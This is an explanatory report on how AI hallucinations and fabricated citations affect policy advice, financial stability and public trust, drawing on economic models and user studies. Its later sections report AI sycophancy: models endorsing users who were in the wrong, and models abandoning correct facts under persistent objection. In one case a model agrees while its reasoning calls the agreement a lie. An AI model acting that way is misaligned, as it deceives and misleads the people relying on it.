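Counting fabricated citations would show how often bad evidence reaches print, but not how much it affects policy, because a minister may ignore an invented study or build a programme on it. Part of the effect depends on whose uncertainty the study changes, and people use "policy uncertainty" in two senses.

Policy uncertainty can mean that policymakers are unsure what a measure will do. A housing minister may not know, for example, whether a rent subsidy will prevent 2,000 evictions or 20,000. It can also mean that firms and the public are unsure what policy will be, as when a landlord does not know whether the subsidy will still exist next year. A study invented by an AI model at first makes the minister too certain about the subsidy's effect. If someone then finds the error, the minister may start to doubt the genuine studies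 too, and the landlord may have to wait while the government rewrites the policy.

### How false precision changes a decision

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out how much a government should do when it is unsure how strongly its own policy works. Suppose the minister wants to prevent 10,000 evictions, or 10 in units of a thousand. Each unit of subsidy prevents one unit of evictions on average, but the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of σ. The loss is the square of the amount by which the policy misses its target. For a dose of *u* units, the expected loss is

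*L*(*u*) = (10 − *u*)² + σ²*u*².

The term (10 − *u*)² is the loss from aiming below the target. The term σ²*u*² grows with the dose, because a larger dose multiplies any mistake about the subsidy's strength. The derivative, −2(10 − *u*) + 2σ²*u*, is zero at *u* = 10/(1 + σ²). If σ is 0.5, the best dose is 8 and the expected loss is 4 + 16 = 20. A dose of 10 would hit the target on average, but its expected loss would be 25.

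Suppose the minister's adviser has one real study, which leaves σ at 0.5, and a chatbot supplies five invented studies of the same size with the same result. Averaging six independent studies divides the standard deviation by √6, so σ appears to be about 0.2, and the adviser recommends 10/1.04, or about 9.6 units.

| Value of σ the adviser uses | Dose | Loss the adviser expects | True expected loss |
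|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (invented studies included) | 9.6 | 3.8 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 (genuine study discounted) | 5 | 50 | 31.3 |

The invented studies raise the true expected loss by only about a sixth, from 20 to 23.3, but they lead the adviser to forecast a loss of 3.8. This error matters when the minister has an alternative, such as a well-tested measure with a known loss of 15. That measure is better than any dose of the subsidy, but the forecast makes the subsidy look far better.

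The last row shows what might happen after a scandal. The minister no longer trusts the genuine study either, treats σ as 1 and almost halves the ideal programme, to 5 units. In this example, too much doubt does more harm than false precision did. The numbers are invented, so the example only illustrates a mechanism.

Invented studies can do more harm if they also change the estimated average effect. If the subsidy's true average effect were zero and σ were still 0.5, a dose of 9.6 would have an expected loss of 123, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

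Central bankers know Brainard's result well. A Banque de France article quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown. But the result applies only to some kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England paper, tested two kinds in a five-equation model of the British economy. Uncertainty about how strongly policy works made a weaker response best, while uncertainty about outside shocks made no difference. In the formula above, an outside shock that averages zero adds the same amount to the expected loss at every dose, so it can't change the best dose. A chatbot that invents a narrow forecast range for the economy would therefore do less damage to this decision than one that invents evidence on the subsidy.

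The economist Alan Blinder, who applied the principle as a central banker, called it "extremely wise" but admitted that it is not robust, according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999). For instance, if officials are unsure how fast a problem grows when left alone, the best response can be stronger than it would be under certainty. In that case, false precision would lead them to do too little.

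### Firms that wait for a decision

Firms have a reason to delay when they don't know what the rules will be and can't easily undo an investment. Suppose a company will earn 30 from a project under a government's draft policy and lose 20 under the likely alternative. Waiting a year for the final decision would avoid the loss but cut the profit to 25. If the company gives the draft a 90% chance of becoming law, investing now is worth 25 on average and waiting is worth 22.5, so it invests. If the government withdraws the draft and the chance falls to 50%, investing now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 12.5, so it waits.

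South Africa's withdrawal of its draft AI policy could have led firms that were planning around it to delay investments. A court challenge can also leave people waiting, as in the US case over teen pregnancy grants, though citations were a small part of that dispute. None of the accounts of these cases measures whether anyone delayed an investment or a programme.

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced the usual measure of economic policy uncertainty. Each month, they count the articles in ten US newspapers that contain a term for the economy, a term for uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress", "deficit" or "regulation". They divide each newspaper's count by its total number of articles, put the ten series on a common scale, average them and set the index's mean to 100 for 1985 to 2009. As a check, trained students read 12,000 articles,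 and an index based on their judgments had a quarterly correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated one.

When the index rises, firms that depend more on government purchases tend to cut investment and hiring. In a statistical model of the US economy, a rise as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 is followed by falls of about 6% in gross investment and 0.35% in employment. Baker and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the uncertainty causes the falls, because governments also change policy in response to the economy. The index partly mixes the two senses of policy uncertainty, since its designers wanted it to include doubts about policies' economic effects.

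A scandal over fabricated citations would probably be too small to show up in the index. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles on the US government shutdowns of 1995–96, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index did not rise much. Other events have far larger effects. WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025) reports that policy uncertainty was among the top concerns about financial stability in a Federal Reserve survey in November 2025, but the examples given were global trade and central bank independence. About 30% of those surveyed named AI as a possible shock, mostly because a change in sentiment about AI could cause large losses on shares.

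### The IMF's account of the danger to finance

Finance is the policy area where official bodies have described the effects of wrong output in most detail. An early account is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, published in August 2023. In it, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa (2023) defined hallucination as a model producing "wrong but plausible-sounding" output and then defending it confidently. They wrote that nobody fully understood the causes, but they mentioned divergence between reference and source data, which they thought possible in large datasets, and the way developers build and train a model. Later research has added other causes, including failure to recall stored facts and tests that reward guessing.

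The note describes several ways in which AI output could harm the financial system. Only some of them require the output to be false.

| Channel | How it would work | Does it need false output? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | A bank takes risks on the basis of a false risk assessment or customer profile | Yes |
| Mispriced risk and herding | Reports repeat the market's optimism, and many institutions buy the same assets | No |
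| Contagion | Misleading information spreads through institutions that use the same few AI providers | Yes |
| Bank runs | AI-generated rumours, or content faked by attackers, frighten depositors | Usually |
| Lost confidence | Customers get bad advice from a chatbot and stop trusting the bank and its AI | Yes |

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expected systems built for individual companies, with better and more transparent training data, to reduce hallucination but not remove it. They wanted people to make decisions and take responsibility for them. Their note lists risks to watch for, but gives no case of a hallucination that caused a financial loss and no estimate of how likely one is.

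### What financial authorities have found since

Researchers have tested herding more directly than any other channel. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Seven months later, two Federal Reserve economists published an experiment that suggests the opposite.

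Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and saw what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their signal and copy the others. The models traded on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models based 0% to 9% of their decisions on other traders' actions instead of the signal, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

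The models were not perfectly logical. The original experiment used neutral colours for its signals. When Hansen and Lee instead used red for a probable high value and green for a probable low one, against the usual association, the models made very few rational decisions. The models also relied too much on their own signals when other people's trades contained useful information. All four models are now old.

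This experiment tests whether models copy other traders, but the IMF's contagion channel involves institutions receiving the same false information. Suppose ten banks each use a different model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of misreading a company's accounts. The chance that all ten misread them is about one in ten trillion. If all ten banks instead use one model's report, the chance is 5%. Every bank could then follow its own "private" information, as Hansen and Lee's models mostly did, and still make the same bad trade.

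Several authorities have therefore focused on how few suppliers there are. New Zealand's central bank warned that relying on a few outside AI providers could raise the risk of "biased, misleading, or fraudulent outputs", according to interest.co.nz's *Reserve Bank says AI could potentially hit borrowers' ability to repay loans*. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the world cloud market at about 64%. This figure overstates how many banks would receive the same error, because banks that share a cloud provider don't necessarily use the same model.

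In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices for institutions that use AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) mentions hallucination as one of several ways a model can perform badly. It also calls it a misconception that having a person involved guarantees effective oversight. One reason it may not is that only experts can easily detect hallucinations, as Danielsson writes in *AI and financial stability* (2025). Danielsson also links hallucinations to questions about cases outside the training data. A financial crisis may well be such a case, and officials would have little time to consult an expert.

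Regulation is uneven. US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*. In Europe, ESRB (2025), a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, proposes more transparency about the use of AI and better-resourced supervisors. Attention has also moved to other dangers. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers about new AI models in August 2026, and his letter was mainly about cybersecurity, according to *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026).

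Central banks also use these models. The European Central Bank tested several methods of identifying risks in its financial stability reports from 2004 to 2025. GPT-based models were more precise than older methods that count words from a dictionary, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*.

### Trials of AI in policy work

The Central Bank of Ireland ran one of the few randomised trials of AI on work of this kind. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, recruited 143 staff, about 7% of the bank's workforce. Participants chose either a document task, with questions about an insurer's financial report, or a data task, with questions about a large insurance dataset. The researchers then randomly gave some participants a tool based on GPT-4o. Graders did not know who had used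 it.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document task, average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Document task, average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data task, average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data task, average time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the document task, the tool raised quality by 17% and cut the time by 34%. It helped most when the answer was in one section of the report, and least when staff had to combine information from the whole document. Staff who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test without AI gained the most. On the data task, the tool lowered quality by 12% and saved no time. The scores don't show how much of that drop came from invented figures rather than other mistakes. Participants reported their own times, so the time results are less reliable than the quality scores.

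In a British exercise in early 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a research and consulting organisation, separately reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects UK growth, from the first search to the final draft. One used ChatGPT, Claude 2 and two AI search tools, and the other used no AI. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) recorded the hours each of them spent.

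| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

Although Egan and colleagues judged the final versions similar in quality, only four of the roughly 20 studies used in each review appeared in both. Two of the three conclusions in each review were similar, but the AI-assisted review recommended that manufacturers embrace robotics, while the other recommended improving the markets in which firms buy training and IT. A minister could therefore have received somewhat different advice from two credible reviews, even if neither cited an invented study. Because only one researcher used each method, the exercise can't show whether the tools or the people caused the difference.

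Claude also made errors that someone had to catch. It wrote that one study did not cover the UK, although a footnote in the study showed that it did. Senior reviewers were more suspicious of the AI-assisted text, partly because no human author could explain every step of its reasoning. This is a small sign that readers may discount sound evidence because of how it was produced, even before they find a mistake.

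*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports on a development policy pilot in which ten researchers used AI tools on 19 evidence products for the UK Foreign Office between October 2024 and April 2025. Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of those on quality, 22% were positive, 28% negative and the rest mixed. The pilot had no comparison group, so it measured impressions rather than results.

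Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, tested AVA, a World Bank system that answers only from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. It links each claim to a page and declines to answer when the library has no support for a claim. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part over five months. The researchers compared people invited to use AVA with people on a waiting list, and found no significant difference in the time AI saved them. But 80% of those without access were using other AI services, so the comparison shows only that AVA saved no more time than the tools people already had.

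The paper's detailed results give weaker evidence that AVA saves time than its abstract does. The abstract links regular use of AVA to 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week. Over the study, however, reported savings from AI fell by 2.8 to 4.8 hours among one-time users and by 0.9 to 1.5 hours among returning users. The difference between these declines, 1.8 to 3.3 hours, is not significant at the 5% level. The larger figures in the abstract match the gap between the two groups at the end of the study, but part of that gap existed at the start. People who found AVA useful were also more likely to come back, so the gap doesn't prove that AVA saved them time.

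All these trials used tools that are now old, and advice based on such tools can change quickly. Haman and Školník, cited by Avis and colleagues, found in 2023 that two thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist, and they firmly advised against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it. The leading models of late 2026 are more accurate still, so the drop in quality on the Irish data task may no longer occur. The trials are more useful for their method than for their results, because they measured the quality of the finished work as well as the time it took.

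### What checking costs

In the British review, AI saved 36 hours before the revision stage, but the extra revisions took 8.75 hours, about a quarter of that saving. Reviewers complained mainly about stilted writing and weak links between studies, so factual errors probably account for only part of the extra work. The net saving of about 27 hours already accounts for the time the researcher spent checking. The Irish document task also shows a gain after whatever checking the staff chose to do.

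Large trials of general AI office tools usually report time saved without a matching measure of errors. APO, an online library of policy research, summarises a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 UK civil servants. The trial suggested a saving of nearly two weeks a year per person, or about 20 minutes per working day. If it takes two minutes to confirm that a cited work exists, an official could use those 20 minutes to confirm ten, but would have no time left to check whether they support the text.

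Officials don't need to check every claim. If a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, an error would create *H* minutes of extra work, and a check takes *c* minutes, the check is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *c*. This assumes that the check always finds the error. With a two-minute check and a 2% chance of error, a claim is worth checking if an error would create more than 100 minutes of extra work. If a better model lowers the chance to 0.2%, the threshold rises to 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

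Withdrawing and correcting a published report would usually take more than 17 hours of staff time, even without counting the effect on policy. The figures behind a recommendation are therefore worth checking even when errors are rare, while a minor detail in an internal note may not be. Page-level citations reduce the time each check takes, so officials can check more claims. When the system abstains, someone still has to find the answer. One AVA user said that if the system kept replying "I don't know", the alternative was to use Google.

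### The missing link to decisions

There is very little direct evidence on how hallucination affects policy outcomes. The scandals show that false citations reached official documents, and the trials measure time, quality or opinions. Baker and colleagues' index tracks uncertainty but does not identify errors in advice as a cause. None of this work traces a model's false statement to a decision and compares the result with what would have happened otherwise.

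Governments' use of generative AI is also hard to observe. *Generative AI experimentation in government*, an OECD review of guidelines in 14 countries, reports that public servants often adopt these tools without formal oversight. If nobody records which parts of a briefing came from a model, researchers can't easily trace a bad decision to the model.

An experiment could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen officials a briefing with a planted false study and others the same briefing without it. Comparing the two groups' recommendations would show how much the study changed the advice. Researchers could then correct the false study and see whether the officials who had read it returned to the original view or became too cautious.

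*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a trial in Sri Lanka that will test how AI affects the use of evidence in policymaking, an effect that "remains untested". The trial will give 30 government officials access to an AI system that searches policy documents and evaluations, and compare them with 30 who don't have it. The researchers will survey the officials and examine how policy documents use evidence. With so few participants, the researchers can reliably detect only a large effect. The registered outcomes also do not include factual errors or the results of the policies. The trial is due to end in January 2028.

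## What errors do to trust in AI and in institutions

A survey of officials, like the one planned in Sri Lanka, can lead to different conclusions from a study of what they write, because people may distrust an AI system and still follow its advice. Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a chatbot is usually right. Reliance is behaviour, such as copying the chatbot's figure into a briefing. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which deserves trust if, for instance, its figures are accurate.

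Over-reliance means following a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. An official who accepts them all accepts 10 errors. A colleague who rejects half of them at random accepts only about 5 errors but loses about 45 right answers. Lower trust alone therefore does not solve the problem. The colleague needs to be more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, which people find difficult.

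### How wording and length affect readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 answers each from a language model and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Those who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' uncertainty.

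The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the bare statements.

Readers responded to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates of the model's accuracy came closer to the truth. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When readers overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

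All the models in that study are obsolete. Leading models of late 2026 are right more often, so the same level of confidence would be closer to their accuracy, but readers would still have to find the wrong answers.

Small differences in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports this rate for different introductory phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Reliance |
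|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A larger experiment from the same year measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. On the questions the system got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with only 33.0% for people who saw its confident answers. On the questions it got right, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%.

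The researchers then added a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to half the answers. Agreement with the system fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, down from 3.25), but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought it was (3.86, down from 3.90).

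This result depends on how often the system was wrong. Kim and colleagues attached the doubts at random, so right answers were as likely to carry one as wrong answers. Among people who saw first-person doubts, a doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. If a share *w* of the answers is wrong, the net effect in percentage points is

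8.4*w* − 3.0(1 − *w*).

This is positive only when *w* is above about 26%. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, doubts expressed at random would lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. The estimates are rough, but they show why an accurate model should express doubt mainly about the answers it is likely to get wrong, which is the aim of the training methods described earlier.

### What people learn from errors

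Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people stop following an AI that keeps giving wrong answers depends on whether they learn that the answers were wrong. The participants, all psychology students, first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In one version of the experiment, the adviser argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions, and in another it argued for the wrong answer to all four. Some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion and others did not.

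In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser always argued against that answer. For comparison, some participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how often people switched to the wrong answer.

| Type of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
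|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up gradually. Their first two experiments support this, but the 67% in the table suggests that seeing right answers confirmed can also increase reliance.

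People may notice that something is wrong without acting on it. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback. Those with the always-wrong adviser thought it made mistakes more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than those with the always-right adviser thought theirs did (3.0). Yet the always-wrong adviser persuaded students on the last question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the always-right one.

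These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and it was instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to give false information. Knowledge also gave some protection. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, it persuaded students in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students were confident on those questions, so an official who knows the subject well may resist a false claim better than one who doesn't.

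Officials rarely get feedback as quickly as these students did. A false citation causes no visible problem until someone looks it up, and the effects of a policy can take years to appear. An official could use a chatbot for months, repeat several of its errors and see no reason to trust it less.

### Whether trust recovers

People react very differently once they learn about an error. In the interviews and written answers reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), reactions to hallucinations ranged from no change to a complete loss of trust. About 31% of participants described a significant loss. Some of them had not known about hallucinations until they saw the survey's example, and one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Only two participants reported using language models less as a result. Another 11% said they adjusted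 their trust to the situation, for example when making an important decision.

Experiments have measured how people's trust in a robot changes after it makes an error and then tries to regain that trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), the average trust score rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot completed a delivery, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. On an information-gathering task, the score was 74.2 after a success and 54.1 after a failure. An apology was better at restoring trust after a failed delivery than after wrong information. People aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust they had regained.

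Explanations may restore trust for longer than apologies do. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people worked with a robot that broke their trust partway through the task. By the end, trust had nearly returned to its earlier level among those who received an explanation, with an average score of 7.89, while the others had recovered only partly, to 6.21. It is uncertain how well this applies to chatbots. Everyone can see when a robot fails to deliver something, and the next delivery shows whether it has improved, but a chatbot can apologise for one invented citation and then supply another that looks just as good.

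### When a model agrees with its user

Users are least likely to notice an error that agrees with what they already think. Sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement or flattery, makes advice less useful because approval is informative only if bad plans get it less often than good ones. Suppose half of a minister's plans are good, and an adviser approves 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Approval then raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 90%. If the adviser approves 51% of the bad plans, approval raises it only to 65%.

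*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, Science) tested 11 models, all now old, on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had described a conflict and whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases, though this figure covers only personal advice.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those whose behaviour it endorsed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. In this experiment and a similar one with imagined conflicts, people also rated the agreeable model 6% to 9% higher on trust and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

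The study had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Even so, the results mean that high user ratings are weak evidence of good advice. A developer who trains a model to please its users could raise their trust while making the model less trustworthy. An official who asks for studies to support a decision already made may be just as satisfied with an overly agreeable answer.

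Models can also give up a correct factual answer when a user keeps objecting. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 100 questions that each contained a false assumption. A second language model played a user who believed the assumption, never conceded, and made a new argument each time. The conversation ended when the tested model stated the false assumption as a general truth, or after 25 turns. The table shows how often the models gave in.

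| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position in its first reply. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek's model correctly replied that the sensors detect metal, and held to this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user even though its reasoning text still described agreement as a lie. For the three commercial models with visible reasoning, their reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of the collapses that the researchers could examine, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors.

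Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the last column describes an extreme case. The results also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek's model gave way within five turns on 50% of the questions when the simulated user adapted its arguments, but on only 20% when it followed a fixed script. This may be why Queen and Zou, who repeated older tests, classed as expired the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Tang and colleagues also found that a weaker position followed 44.3% of turns with emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of those with plain disagreement.

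*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", a neutral question that contains no new information. When the user asserted something false, the models changed 15% to 34%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

### Errors in the news and trust in its sources

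When a chatbot misreports an organisation, readers may blame the organisation as well as the chatbot, and broadcasters worry about this happening with news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, including the BBC, had journalists assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

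The 45% includes answers with serious sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, which include outdated information as well as hallucinated details, affected 20%. These add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers must have had both. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

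These results are for the assistants as they were in 2025, and all four companies have released newer models since. The EBU and BBC noted improvements over an earlier BBC study, although the two studies were too different to compare directly.

In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Barbara Massing, the German broadcaster's director general, predicted that with so many faulty answers people will "at some point not know what they should believe anymore". The study did not test this prediction, since it examined only answers and not readers. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the opposite could also happen. Readers who never compare an answer with the original report get no feedback, so they may go on trusting an unreliable assistant. If the answer attributes a false claim to a broadcaster, they may even believe the claim because they trust the broadcaster.

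### What one fabricated citation tells the public

A fabricated citation in an official report can reasonably lower trust in the department's other reports. Suppose, in an invented example, that readers think 20% of departments are careless, and that a careless department puts a fabricated citation in 20% of its reports, while a careful one does so in 1%. A fabricated citation is then 20 times as likely in a careless department's report as in a careful one's, so finding one should raise readers' estimate of the chance that the department is careless from 20% to about 83%.

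A clean report changes the odds that a department is careless much less. Careless departments produce one 80% of the time and careful departments 99% of the time, so each clean report multiplies the odds by only 0.81. Readers would need about 14 clean reports in a row to return to their original estimate of 20%. Trust can therefore fall quickly and recover slowly even if readers are rational. Recovery also requires someone to check the later reports and publish the results, since otherwise readers can't know they are clean.

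A department could regain trust faster by explaining what went wrong and showing that it now checks every citation, because readers would then have a reason to expect fewer errors. ENISA's correction log contained only "References edited", which gave readers no such reason.

The amount of trust lost in a real case is harder to measure. A survey taken only after a scandal can't separate its effect from distrust that already existed. Researchers would need surveys from before and after, and a similar department without a scandal for comparison. Even then, they could easily miss a small effect. If trust in a department fell from 50% to 47%, the margin of error on the difference between two surveys of 1,000 people each would be about 4.4 points. A randomised experiment, in which only some people read about the fabricated citations, would isolate the effect better, but it would measure the reaction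 to one story rather than a lasting change.

### Whether to disclose the use of AI

The contract rules introduced in Australia and Canada require consultants to tell their government clients about their use of AI, but a department must still decide what to tell the public. One argument for disclosure is that it protects trust, because people who know about the AI from the start won't feel deceived later. The argument against is that the label itself lowers trust, even when the text is good.

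One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues supports the second argument. They showed 801 people replies written by AI, but told some of them that a person had written the reply. On seven-point scales, people rated the supposedly human replies 0.56 points higher for competence and 1.09 points higher for integrity. Yet the label had no significant effect on how much the replies changed people's views of the conflict or their willingness to make amends. Labelling the advice as AI-written therefore lowered readers' trust in it without making them detectably more careful.

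The experiment by Cheng's group tests disclosure better than Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment does, because it changed only the label on the same text. Jones and colleagues' experiment seems to show the opposite effect, with AI advisers persuading people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the humans and the AI wrote their own arguments, so the AI may simply have argued better.

The argument that disclosure protects trust depends on what happens when hidden AI use is discovered. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a department by 0.6 points, and discovery of undisclosed use would lower it by 3 points. Hiding the AI then loses less trust on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A department that cares only about its trust ratings would therefore have a reason to stay silent whenever it expects nobody to check. Under these assumptions, protecting trust is a weak reason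 to disclose, and a fall in trust does no harm if readers trusted the text too much before.

A better reason for disclosure is that it can tell readers what to check. "We used AI in preparing this report" gives readers the same reason to doubt every page. "Staff used a chatbot to format the citations, and a librarian then looked up all 67" identifies the risk and what the department did about it. Readers might react quite differently to such a statement than participants did to the bare label in the experiment, which also concerned personal advice rather than government reports.
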